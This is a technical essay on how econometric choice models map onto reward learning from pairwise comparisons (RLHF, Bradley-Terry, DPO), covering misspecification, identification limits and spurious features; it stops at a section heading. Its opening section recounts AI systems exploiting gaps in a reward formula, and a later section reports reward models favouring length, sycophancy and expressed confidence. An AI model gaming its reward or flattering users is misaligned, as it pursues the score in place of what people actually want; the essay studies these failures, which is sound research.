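# Misspecified choice models in reward learning from pairwise comparisons, and whether nonparametric adaptive questioning helps

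## The shared model behind choice surveys and reward models

Reward learning from pairwise comparisons gives an AI system a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare thousands of pairs of the system's outputs and choose the one they prefer in each pair. Engineers train a neural network, called a reward model, to give every output a single score that accounts for those choices. Then they train the system itself to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one of several stages in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

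Reward learning exists because hand-written goals work badly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward formula would suit a household robot and list systems that earned high rewards by exploiting a gap in the formula, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. In the methods they survey, the reward model is the only source of information about the objective, so if its scores measure something other than what people want, the system trains toward that instead.

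Economists and the engineers who build reward models both infer what people value from what they choose. Economists have done this for more than half a century, to forecast travel demand or, in one case, to estimate the monetary value of the recreation that Alaskans lost through the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Their main tool is the random utility model, and their estimates can be badly wrong when the assumed model is wrong. Engineers fit reward models with the same equations, so it matters which of the economists' errors carry over. It also matters whether those errors could be avoided by selecting each comparison based on earlier answers and assuming no formula for utility.

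### Utility plus error

The model began in psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of each stimulus varies at random around an average, and that the person picks the stimulus with the larger impression at that moment (McFadden 1976, *Quantal Choice Analysis*). In 1959 Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when further options become available. He deduced that each option must have a fixed scale value to which its choice probability is proportional. Jacob Marschak brought both approaches into economics in 1960, in one paper of his own and another with H. D. Block. In 1974 Daniel McFadden started from a theory of how a population of utility maximizers chooses and derived the conditional logit model, a version that economists could estimate from data.

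In McFadden's version the utility of option $i$ is

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

$V_i$ is the systematic utility, the part of option $i$'s utility that depends on its describable features. In reward learning, it is called the reward. The error $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. The person picks the option with the highest total utility, so the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is the probability that $V_i + \varepsilon_i$ exceeds $V_j + \varepsilon_j$.

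The error in a choice model has two interpretations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that psychologists treated choice itself as probabilistic, while McFadden treated each person's choices as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's lack of information. The teaching notes *Static Discrete Choice Models* follow McFadden, defining the error as something the chooser observes and the econometrician does not. McFadden pointed out that the two interpretations are formally equivalent. The choice probabilities are the same whether one subject draws a new utility function for each choice or an experimenter draws a new person with fixed tastes for each choice.

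That equivalence let economists borrow the psychologists' mathematics without giving up the assumption that consumers are rational. It is a problem for reward learning, because different preferences can produce the same percentages. If 70% of comparisons favor one response, everybody may lean slightly toward it, or 70% of people may firmly want it and 30% firmly not.

### From Gumbel errors to the logistic curve

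To get numbers out of the model, the analyst has to choose a distribution for the errors. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-\mu x})$, where a larger $\mu$ means less noise. Suppose the errors of the two options are independent draws from this distribution, and let $d = V_i - V_j$.

The person picks $i$ when $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + d$. Hold $\varepsilon_i$ at some value $x$ for the moment. Then the probability of picking $i$ is $\exp(-e^{-\mu(x+d)})$. Now average this over all values of $x$, weighting each by its density $\mu e^{-\mu x}\exp(-e^{-\mu x})$. The substitution $t = e^{-\mu x}$ turns the average into a simple integral:

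$$P(i \succ j) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t\,(1+e^{-\mu d})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu (V_i - V_j)}} .$$

This is the logistic curve. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* derives it from the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same $\mu$ follows a logistic distribution, then extends it to any number of options. The probability of choosing $i$ is then $e^{\mu V_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\mu V_j}$ over all options $j$ on offer. Economists call this formula logit, or binary logit when there are two options. The link function is the curve that turns a difference in systematic utility into a probability of choice. Thurstone's normal errors give a different link, the cumulative normal curve, and econometricians call the resulting model probit.

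Researchers chose the Gumbel distribution for convenience, not because they had measured people's errors and found that shape. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the resulting formula "analytically convenient". In 1976, McFadden judged the computation with normal errors and correlated tastes impractical for more than four options. With only two options, though, the normal curve is about as easy to compute as the logistic one, so ease of computation does not justify using the logistic curve in reward models.

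The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the logit model with a change of variable. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. For example, if two responses have scores 2 and 1 and $\mu = 1$, the logit formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. Bradley–Terry with strengths $e^2 = 7.389$ and $e^1 = 2.718$ gives the same probability, $7.389/(7.389+2.718) = 0.731$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also notes that the standard reward-model formula is a binary logit.

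### A survey and a training run, side by side

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between options that the researcher describes by their attributes. Almost every part of it has a direct counterpart in a reward-model training run.

| | Discrete choice experiment | Reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Products, journeys or treatments, each a bundle of attributes such as price and duration | Two responses to the same prompt, usually from a language model |
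| Respondents | A sample from the population whose values the researcher wants to know | Annotators, a small group whose choices stand in for those of all users |
| Fitted function | Usually a weighted sum of attributes | A neural network that reads prompt and response and returns one number |
| Likelihood | Logit probability of each option chosen | The same, with two options |
| Use of the result | The worth of each attribute, forecasts of demand | The objective for further training |

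In a teaching example from NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling*, each respondent completes eight tasks, choosing each time among three unnamed brands or none of them. The brand numbers only show the order in the list, so the researcher can explain choices only through the brands' attributes. The model assigns each attribute level a number, called its part-worth, and adds up an option's part-worths to get its systematic utility. The researcher looks for the part-worths that make the observed choices most probable.

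A reward model has no list of attributes. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, as Lambert describes. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} ,$$

which is the negative logarithm of the binary logit probability. With scores of 2 and 1, an annotator who chooses the higher-scoring response contributes a loss of 0.31, and one who chooses the other contributes 1.31. Training nudges the two scores apart in the first case and together in the second, and the second nudge is nearly three times as strong. If many annotators judged the same pair and a share $p$ of them preferred the first response, the nudges would balance at a score gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$. A 73% majority makes a gap of 1,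 a 90% majority a gap of 2.2.

A score gap is therefore a rate of agreement on a stretched scale. It reflects how strongly people feel only to the extent that people who care more also agree more. Engineers also usually lack a stable rate of agreement for each pair. The comparisons cover a tiny part of all possible responses, and the network fills in the rest from whatever similarities it has learned.

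### From scores to behavior

A researcher can read a dozen part-worths and notice that one has an absurd sign. Reward scores go straight into an optimizer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual objective. Call the language model's rule for producing responses its policy $\pi$, and call the policy before this stage of training $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Training seeks

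$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score. The second penalizes drift from the base policy, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is included because reward scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the annotators saw. If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$.

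The exponential magnifies small errors in the score. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the base policy and their scores differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimized policy produces the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta = 5$, 148 times as often. Halpern and colleagues make the same point more generally: aggregation errors that look minor when engineers fit the reward can become large in the policy. A survey researcher who reports a part-worth 20% too high has made a 20% error, but the effect of an error in a reward model depends on how strongly the policy is then optimized.

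Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the same Bradley–Terry likelihood directly to the policy, without a separate reward model.

### What choices can and cannot reveal

Suppose the model is exactly right and data are unlimited. Even then some features of utility stay out of reach.

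Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every option's utility leaves them unchanged. The level of utility is therefore arbitrary. In reward learning, each prompt has its own arbitrary level because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Rawat gives a small example with DPO in which the "prompt" is an engine with low or high mileage and the "responses" are to keep or replace it. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, and the method returns 0.24 and −1.26. At high mileage, the true rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, and it returns 0.30 and −0.40. The gap between keeping and replacing is correct in both cases, but the level shifts by −0.76 at low mileage and +0.10 at high mileage.

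This does not harm policy optimization, since a constant added to the scores of all the responses to a prompt cancels out of the optimal policy. But comparing raw scores across prompts cannot show that users are happier with the poems than with the tax advice, because every comparison in the data is between responses to the same prompt.

The scale of utility also cannot be identified, except relative to noise. The probability formula contains only the product $\mu(V_i - V_j)$, so doubling both the utility differences and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. Analysts set $\mu$ to 1 by convention, and EPFL's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* include a warning that a parameter may exist even if it can't be identified. As noise approaches infinity, all options become equally likely, and as it approaches zero, the best option always wins. With $\mu$ fixed, more careful annotators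 therefore produce larger score gaps than others with the same tastes.

Economists avoid the scale problem by taking ratios. If a minute of travel has a coefficient of −0.05 and a pound of fare has −0.25, a minute is worth 20 pence. Halving the noise doubles both coefficients, so the minute is still worth 20 pence. A reward model usually has no price among its inputs, so it has nothing to divide by. If the noise is the same everywhere, the choice of $\beta$ can compensate for it, because only the product of $\beta$ and the score affects the optimal policy. But if annotators judge poems less consistently than arithmetic, score gaps between poems shrink, and the optimizer does less to improve poems even if people care about them just as much.

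### What a wrong model converges to

Misspecification means that the true process behind the choices is not among those the fitted model can represent. One might expect the fitting to break down in that case, or at least to wander. In general it does neither. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) states the standard result: under regularity conditions, maximum likelihood with a wrong model converges to the parameter whose predictions lie closest to the truth in KL divergence. Statisticians call that limit the pseudo-true value. For a Bradley–Terry fit it is the set of scores that minimizes

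$$\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} \rho_{ij}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(i\succ j)\,\|\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

where $P(i\succ j)$ is the true share of people who choose $i$ over $j$ and $\rho_{ij}$ is how often the pair comes up in the data. The weights $\rho_{ij}$ are a fact about the data collection. When the model is right they do not affect the limit, as long as the compared pairs link all the options together, because one set of scores makes every term zero. When it is wrong, they help to decide the answer.

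In an invented example, fifty of a hundred people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, ten rank them A, C, B, and forty rank them B, C, A. Each person is consistent. Sixty prefer A to B, ninety prefer B to C, and sixty prefer A to C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three figures, because the score gap between A and C would have to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

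Suppose the engineers collect all three pairs equally often. With unlimited data, the best-fitting scores put B above A by 0.15 and A above C by 1.03. The reward model ranks B first, although A beats each of the others 60% to 40%. Now suppose they collect only A against B and B against C. The fit puts A above B by 0.41 and B above C by 2.20. A ranks first, and the model matches every share in the data exactly, but it also implies that 93% of people prefer A to C, when only 60% do. The winner changes with the choice of questions even though people's answers are the same, and in the second case the engineers could not detect the problem from their data.

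*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version for choices close to even odds. In that case, the pseudo-true scores are a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds of people's choices. The paper concludes that which pairs are compared and how they are sampled shape the learned reward as much as human values do. It too constructs a three-item case in which the fit reverses the order of the top two.

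More data does not help with this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) simulated one set of choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model and another that violated it but was designed to have the same pseudo-true scores. As the sample grew, the fitted scores approached the same target in both settings, so an engineer watching them converge would see little sign of misspecification. With 128 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points in the well-specified setting and 10.2 in the misspecified one. With 131,072 comparisons, the error in the well-specified setting had fallen to 2.8 points, and the error in the misspecified setting was still larger.

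### Letting tastes vary

The three groups in the invented example have different tastes, and economists have a standard model for that. Mixed logit supposes that each person chooses according to a logit, but with personal weights $\alpha$ on the features $x$, and that the weights vary over the population with some distribution $G$. For two options the share of people who choose $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \int \sigma\big(\alpha\cdot(x_i - x_j)\big)\,dG(\alpha).$$

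When $G$ consists of a few discrete types, the model is called a latent class model. When $G$ has a single type, the formula reduces to ordinary logit, which the standard reward model uses.

McFadden illustrates what the extra layer does with a choice between a bicycle and a pony, which depends almost entirely on whether someone prefers animals or machines. Between two bicycles that differ in color, that preference favors neither, so small random errors decide. Both pairs might split fifty-fifty, and ordinary logit would treat the two splits alike.

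In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees that suitable features and a suitable $G$ exist but, as McFadden and Train say, gives no practical guidance on finding them. It also does not guarantee that a given dataset is enough to determine them. A mixed logit contains many utilities for each option where a reward model has one, so anyone who needs a single number to optimize still has to decide how to combine them.

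### Four assumptions

The reward-model likelihood bundles together four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The utility formula specifies how systematic utility depends on an option's features. In a typical choice survey it is a sum of part-worths, so it can't represent, for example, a feature that people value only in combination with another. Reward models assume far less about the form of this dependence. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyzes the neural reward model as nonparametric logistic regression. "Nonparametric" means that some part of the model has no fixed formula. Here that part is the reward function, while the logistic curve applied to reward differences is fixed.

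The link function is the curve that maps the gap between two items' scores to the probability of choosing one over the other. It could have another shape, and Halpern and colleagues note that different noise structures lead to different training objectives. The standard likelihood also assumes the same curve for every pair and every annotator, so a given score gap always corresponds to the same probability.

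The model also assumes that everyone has the same utility function. Annotators are then interchangeable, and when two of them disagree, at least one made a random error. The alternative is heterogeneity, where people differ in what they want or in how noisily they choose.

Last, each option has a single score, which does not depend on the option it is compared with. If a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, these scores imply an even larger majority for A over C. The Bradley–Terry model therefore cannot represent circular preferences, in which a majority prefers C to A.

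The assumptions are logically separate, but in the data a violation of one can look like a violation of another. In the invented example, each person has a consistent ranking and only the assumption that everyone shares one utility is false, yet an engineer who saw only the pooled shares would find that no single score fits them. Differences in taste can also look like a wrong link function, because averaging logistic curves over people with different tastes generally gives a curve that is not logistic. A bigger network relaxes the assumption about the utility formula but not the other three.

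## When the utility formula is wrong: attribute surveys and neural networks

The utility formula in a typical choice survey is a sum of part-worths, so each attribute adds the same amount whatever else the option contains. People's tastes often depend on how attributes combine, and a small invented example shows how this can affect a ranking.

Suppose a café asks its customers about two additions to coffee, sugar and caramel syrup. Plain coffee has a true utility of 0, and either addition alone raises it to 2. Coffee with both is too sweet, so its utility is only 1, which is still higher than plain coffee's. All the customers share these utilities and their choices follow the logistic curve exactly, so the model is wrong only in assuming that the utilities of the two additions sum. The café asks about all six pairs of the four coffees equally often and collects unlimited answers.

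| Coffee | True utility | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Sugar | 2 | 0.39 |
| Syrup | 2 | 0.39 |
| Sugar and syrup | 1 | 0.79 |

The additive model ranks coffee with both sugar and syrup first. It predicts that 60% of customers would choose that coffee over coffee with sugar alone, but only 27% do. Syrup adds 2 to the utility of plain coffee and subtracts 1 from the utility of sugared coffee, but the additive model has only one part-worth for syrup, which must be some average of the two effects. That average is positive here, as is the one for sugar, so the model has to rank the coffee with both additions highest.

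The usual fix is an interaction term, an extra adjustment that applies only when both additions are present. A value of −3 recovers all four utilities. But the café can estimate the term only if customers compare the coffee that has both additions with the others. If the survey leaves that coffee out, part-worths of 2 and 2 match every answer, and the model predicts a utility of 4 for it.

### How far off the estimates are

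Nobody knows real respondents' true utilities, so nobody can measure the error directly. In *How wrong can you be?*, Torres, Hanley and Riera (2010) therefore simulated the respondents. The attributes were water quality, two other environmental attributes and a cost, all taken from a survey about beaches in a bay in Mallorca. Each of the 600 simulated people made six choices, each among two packages of changes and the status quo.

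The true effect of water quality on utility was a straight line, a mild curve, a strong curve or a series of steps. To each set of choices Torres and colleagues fitted a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a form with a separate value for each level. They repeated all twelve combinations 1,000 times and compared the estimated willingness to pay for cleaner water with the true one. These are the average errors of the straight-line fit, for an improvement from pollution level 6 to level 2 and for one that stops halfway, at level 4:

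| True effect of water quality | Error for the full improvement | Error for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0% | 0% |
| Mild curve | −2.4% | +17% |
| Strong curve | −6.7% | +180% |
| Steps | −1.2% | +5% |

The errors are small for the full improvement but large for half of it. Under the strong curve, going from 6 to 2 is truly worth €7.50, but the first half of that improvement accounts for only €1.25. The straight line puts the total at €6.99 and divides it evenly, so it values the first half at €3.50. A survey analyst who checked the model against the full improvement could find it satisfactory and still be badly wrong about the more modest policy, which a government is more likely to adopt.

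The quadratic curve and the separate values were off by less than 0.2% on average in all these cases, including those where the truth was a straight line. Flexibility did reduce precision slightly. With a straight-line truth, the typical error in valuing the half improvement rose from about €0.09 to €0.13, on a true value of €5.25. Torres and colleagues recommend accepting this small loss to guard against choosing the wrong form, and note that linear forms are nonetheless very common in published choice models.

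Mistakes about cost can increase these errors, because willingness to pay is a ratio with the weight on cost as its denominator. Torres and colleagues gave the simulated people different cost weights, then fitted a model with one weight for everyone. The errors from a wrong attribute form grew, "in some cases by a factor of 3.5". Small errors grew the most in proportion. One rose from 1.7% to 6.0%, while the error from fitting a straight line to the strong curve rose from 8.7% to 11.0%. Two mistakes could also partly cancel. The 8.7% error fell to 3.0% when the fitted model let cost weights vary but assumed the wrong distribution. In a harsher version, with a second, much wider source of variation in the cost weight, the one-weight model was off by about half whichever form it used for water quality.

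All of these truths are still additive, in that each attribute has its own line or curve and the contributions add up. Torres and colleagues also simulated people for whom the value of cleaner water depended on a second environmental attribute. The term in their utility was

$$-2.1\, X_1^{\alpha} X_2^{1-\alpha},$$

where $X_1$ is the pollution level and $X_2$ the other attribute. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the improvement from 6 to 2 is worth €3.91, €3.11 or €1.78, depending on whether $X_2$ is at 8, 6 or 3. The additive straight line has only one answer, about €3.41, which is 13% too low in the first case, 10% too high in the next and 91% too high in the last.

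The flexible forms did no better here, giving about €3.44, because even a flexible curve for water quality can't change with the level of another attribute. Flexible curves therefore protect against misspecified curvature but not against interactions. The error from interactions also varies a lot. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the errors from assuming additivity ranged from −7% to +13% for the same improvement, smaller than some of the errors that curvature alone produced. Torres and colleagues conclude that the kind of dependence between attributes matters more than non-additivity itself. These results come from one survey design and a handful of parameter values, so the percentages shouldn't be read as typical error rates.

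Real surveys can at least show whether the formula makes a difference. In *Specification of the Utility Function in Discrete Choice Experiments*, van der Pol, Currie and colleagues asked members of the public about waiting times for hip and knee replacement, then estimated willingness to wait for different patient profiles under three utility formulas. The linear formula gave much longer acceptable waits than the nonlinear ones, which fitted the answers better. Willingness to wait is another ratio, with the utility cost of waiting as the denominator, so a wrong formula for that one attribute can shift the estimate for every patient profile. A health service that set its targets from the linear model would have let people wait longer than the better-fitting models support. In some other health surveys, more complex formulas fitted better but hardly changed the estimates of willingness to pay.

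### Bounds instead of a formula

An analyst can add terms for interactions, but their number grows quickly. With six attributes at three levels each, an additive model has 12 part-worths. Including all two-way interactions would add 60 more, and a separate utility for every combination would take 728 numbers. The simulated survey of Torres and colleagues had only 36 distinct pairs, chosen to estimate separate effects, not interactions.

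Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, works out what people's choices imply without assuming a utility formula. Someone who would pay $30 for a restored stream but not $80 values it at between $30 and $80. Choices among options with several attributes produce many inequalities of this kind, and a linear program (a standard method for optimizing under such constraints) finds the lowest and highest values that satisfy all of them.

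Utility must still be continuous and quasi-concave, and more of an attribute must never make an option worse. Quasi-concavity means roughly that people like a mixture of two options at least as much as the worse of the two. When a person's choices contradict one another under these restrictions, Banzhaf adds the smallest adjustments to utility, measured in dollars, that remove the contradiction. These adjustments replace the random error in an ordinary random utility model.

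Banzhaf applied the method to a survey about restoring streams, forests and bird populations in the southern Appalachians. The average household's willingness to pay for a given set of improvements was between $44 and $210. A mixed logit fitted to the same survey gave $49. The average adjustment in the new method was about $0.75, and 97% of observations needed no adjustment. The average error in the mixed logit was about $75.

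The comparison of errors is somewhat unfair to the mixed logit, because the new method is designed to make the errors small and can give each household its own utility function. The interval is more informative. If the analyst doesn't assume a formula and an error distribution, the survey is compatible with an average value more than four times the mixed logit's estimate, which means that much of that model's apparent precision came from its assumptions.

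The method assumes that adding more of an attribute never makes an option worse. That is reasonable for cleaner streams, but it would fail in the café, where a customer who prefers sugar alone to sugar and syrup at the same price would count as having made a mistake. It also fits written answers poorly, since extra length or confidence improves an answer only up to a point. The method needs a price to express the values in, and several choices from each person or from a group that the analyst is willing to treat as one person. Reward learning usually lacks the price and needs a single score to optimize, so these bounds can't readily replace a reward model.

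### What the network fixes, given enough data

Reward models avoid the additive formula's limitation in a different way. The network's last layer computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers construct from the whole text, and one of those features can be "sugar and syrup together". Given enough comparisons among the four coffees, a network would rank the sickly one correctly. If engineers freeze the language model and train only the last layer, the features are fixed in advance, and the café's error returns in a milder form.

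How much data is enough? Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, derive a bound. Let $\ell(r)$ be the average log-likelihood that a reward function $r$ would achieve on unlimited data, $\hat\ell(r)$ the average on the comparisons collected, $r^*$ the true reward, $\hat r$ the fitted one, and $\mathcal F$ the set of functions that the network can represent. Then

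$$\ell(r^*) - \ell(\hat r)\;\le\; 2\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\big|\ell(r)-\hat\ell(r)\big| \;+\; \inf_{r\in\mathcal F}\big[\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\big].$$

The last term is the approximation error, which is what remains if even the best network of that size can't match the true reward. In the café it is the whole problem. A bigger network shrinks it. The other term is the stochastic error, which comes from having a limited sample, and a bigger network makes it larger because there are more ways to fit the noise. If engineers let the network grow with the number of comparisons $N$ at the right pace, the bound on the squared error in the scores falls roughly in proportion to

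$$N^{-s/(d+2s)},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $s$ measures how smooth the true reward is.

This rate is slow when $d$ is large. With $s = 2$ and 10 input dimensions, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 100 dimensions, it takes about 4.5 quadrillion times as many. Text has far more dimensions than that, so the theorem can't explain why reward models work with the datasets engineers have. Presumably the qualities people care about vary in far fewer ways than text does, and a pretrained language model already represents many of them.

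The guarantee also requires the true reward to be bounded and smooth, the number of possible responses to be finite, and the comparisons to connect all the responses well. If some responses hardly ever appear, the bound becomes useless, as with the missing coffee in the café example. The analyst must also know the link function, and a single reward function must underlie all the choices. The theorem therefore removes the assumption about the utility formula but still relies on the other three.

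The analysis is more encouraging about ranking the best response first, which doesn't require accurate scores for everything and is easier if the best response usually wins by a clear majority. Luo and colleagues measure regret, the true reward lost by acting on the fitted scores. Without any condition on majorities, their bound on regret grows with the cube root of the squared error in the scores. As majorities become clearer, the bound approaches being proportional to the squared error, which is much better when the error is small.

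Simulations by Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained networks between 4 and 4,096 units wide and between 3 and 13 layers deep on 16,384 simulated comparisons, with a reward that was a wavy function of ten inputs. Regret fell as the networks grew and rose again for the largest, but a broad range of sizes came close to the best result, so engineers don't need to guess the right size exactly. Regret also rose when they replaced the choice probabilities in part of the training data with near-even odds. The simulated choices followed the same link function that the network assumed, so these experiments test only how well a network learns an unknown reward.

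### Features that arrive together

Survey designers construct the options themselves, so they can vary water quality and cost separately. Engineers mostly lack this advantage because they usually compare responses written by a language model, in which some features occur together.

Suppose that in the training data every answer with a worked example is long, and every answer without one is short. One reward model gives a point for the example, another gives a point for length, and a third gives half a point for each. All three predict the same choices, so more comparisons from the same source cannot distinguish them. If the policy then learns during optimization to write long answers without examples, the three models score those answers 0, 1 and 0.5.

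Features in real data overlap only partly, so a correctly specified model with unlimited data would give an irrelevant feature no weight. But if the model misses part of what people value, it can give weight to an irrelevant feature that correlates with the missing part, and adding more data doesn't remove that weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which DPO comes to rely on such spurious features, for policies whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features. Preferred responses may contain more of the spurious feature on average, or differences in the spurious feature may correlate with differences in the features that people care about. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more data from it doesn't remove them.

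There is some empirical evidence of this. In the robotics simulations of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard reward learners improved slightly with more comparisons and then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to a growing reliance on spurious features. In language data, the best-known suspected spurious feature is response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets and that reward models have favored length since RLHF was first used on language models. The direction of the bias depends on the data, though. On mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models markedly favored shorter responses, while a model trained to separate causal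 from non-causal features gave nearly constant average scores across lengths.

Length sometimes matters, so a reward model whose scores don't vary with length isn't necessarily a good one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two ways to remove the effect of length from a reward model. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. The larger problem, according to the paper, is that length is correlated with other features, especially sycophancy and expressed confidence, so removing the reward for one can push the optimizer toward the others.

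Moya and colleagues try to separate the features with new data. They add ties, pairs of responses that are equally good and differ only in spurious features, and label either one the winner with equal probability. If the model's score gap on such a pair is $m$, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$. Training on the tie therefore pulls the two scores together. A tie that already has equal scores contributes nothing, so Moya and colleagues select the ties on which the current model's gap is largest. This is a simple form of adaptive design, with the difference that nobody has to answer the questions.

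One experiment trained a small language model to recommend one of two hotels. The true utility depended on price, distance, star rating and a random amount specific to each hotel. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with utility in the training data and negatively in the test data. The model chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time with 500 ties picked at random, and 92.1% of the time with 500 ties picked by score gap. On another task, which planted emojis in safe and unsafe answers, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%, respectively.

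This remedy requires someone to know which changes don't affect an answer's quality. The experimenters know this for invented hotels because they wrote the utility function, but it is much harder to know for essays or legal advice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead asks people for the reasons behind their choices, and its method still worked when 75% of the reasons were missing. Both remedies add information that the original comparisons didn't contain.

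### When the policy doubles as the reward model

DPO is also limited by what its network can represent, because it can fit only scores that some available policy implies. To get a response's implied score, DPO divides the response's probability under the policy by its probability under the base policy. The score is the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by the weight on the KL penalty, plus a constant for each prompt.

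Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited data, DPO converges to the pseudo-true reward among those implied by the available policies. If no available policy implies the true reward, the result depends on which pairs the engineers collected, even when people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1 and equal probabilities under the base policy. The policy has one adjustable number $\theta$ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make X more likely only by making Y less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between X and Z. People prefer X to Z 73% of the time, and with a penalty weight of 1 the fit sets $\theta$ close to 1 to match. The probability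 of X doubles to 67%. The probability of Y, the best response, drops from 33% to 9%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

If the engineers collect all three pairs equally often, the fit sets $\theta$ to about −0.43. Y then rises to 48% and the average true reward to 2.17. Two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model first, would have raised the average reward with this same policy if it had learned the rewards accurately.

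A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but the number of possible responses is larger still, so Gopalan and colleagues expect that it can't express most true rewards. Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra adjustable score. A penalty keeps these scores to combinations that wouldn't change the policy RLHF arrives at, so they can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. The base model answered 25% correctly, the DPO version 27% and the AuxDPO version 39%. Two other variants of DPO reached about 32% and 33%. These results make AuxDPO look useful, but they are weaker evidence that the restricted policy class limited DPO, because AuxDPO also changes the training in other ways.

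Whether a separate reward model is safer depends on which model is limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimization. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimal behavior, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF then optimizes the policy for the wrong scores. This second case is realistic, and Shi and colleagues mention a system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When both are limited, either method can do better.

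With limited data, RLHF has another advantage over DPO if the true reward depends on only a few features. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which $k$ of $d$ features matter. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted under a limit on the number of features it uses has error of order $k\log d/n$, up to smaller logarithmic factors. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't get this advantage because the reward's simple structure doesn't carry over to the policy's parameters.

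One response to a bad choice of pairs is to keep choosing new ones, as online DPO does by drawing comparisons from the policy as it changes during training. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF when the reward model and the policy are limited in matching ways. But when only the policy is limited, they construct an example in which online DPO performs no better than ordinary DPO and worse than RLHF, even with a sampling rule designed to bring it close to RLHF's objective.

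## When the link from utility to choice is wrong

A large enough network can learn almost any utility function from suitable comparisons, but its training loss still uses the logistic curve to convert score gaps into choice probabilities. Engineers pick that curve before they see any choices. If people's choices follow a different curve, the mismatch distorts the fitted scores. Often the responses stay in the right order but the gaps between their scores are wrong, and the policy depends on both the order and the gaps.

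### Ranking by average win rate
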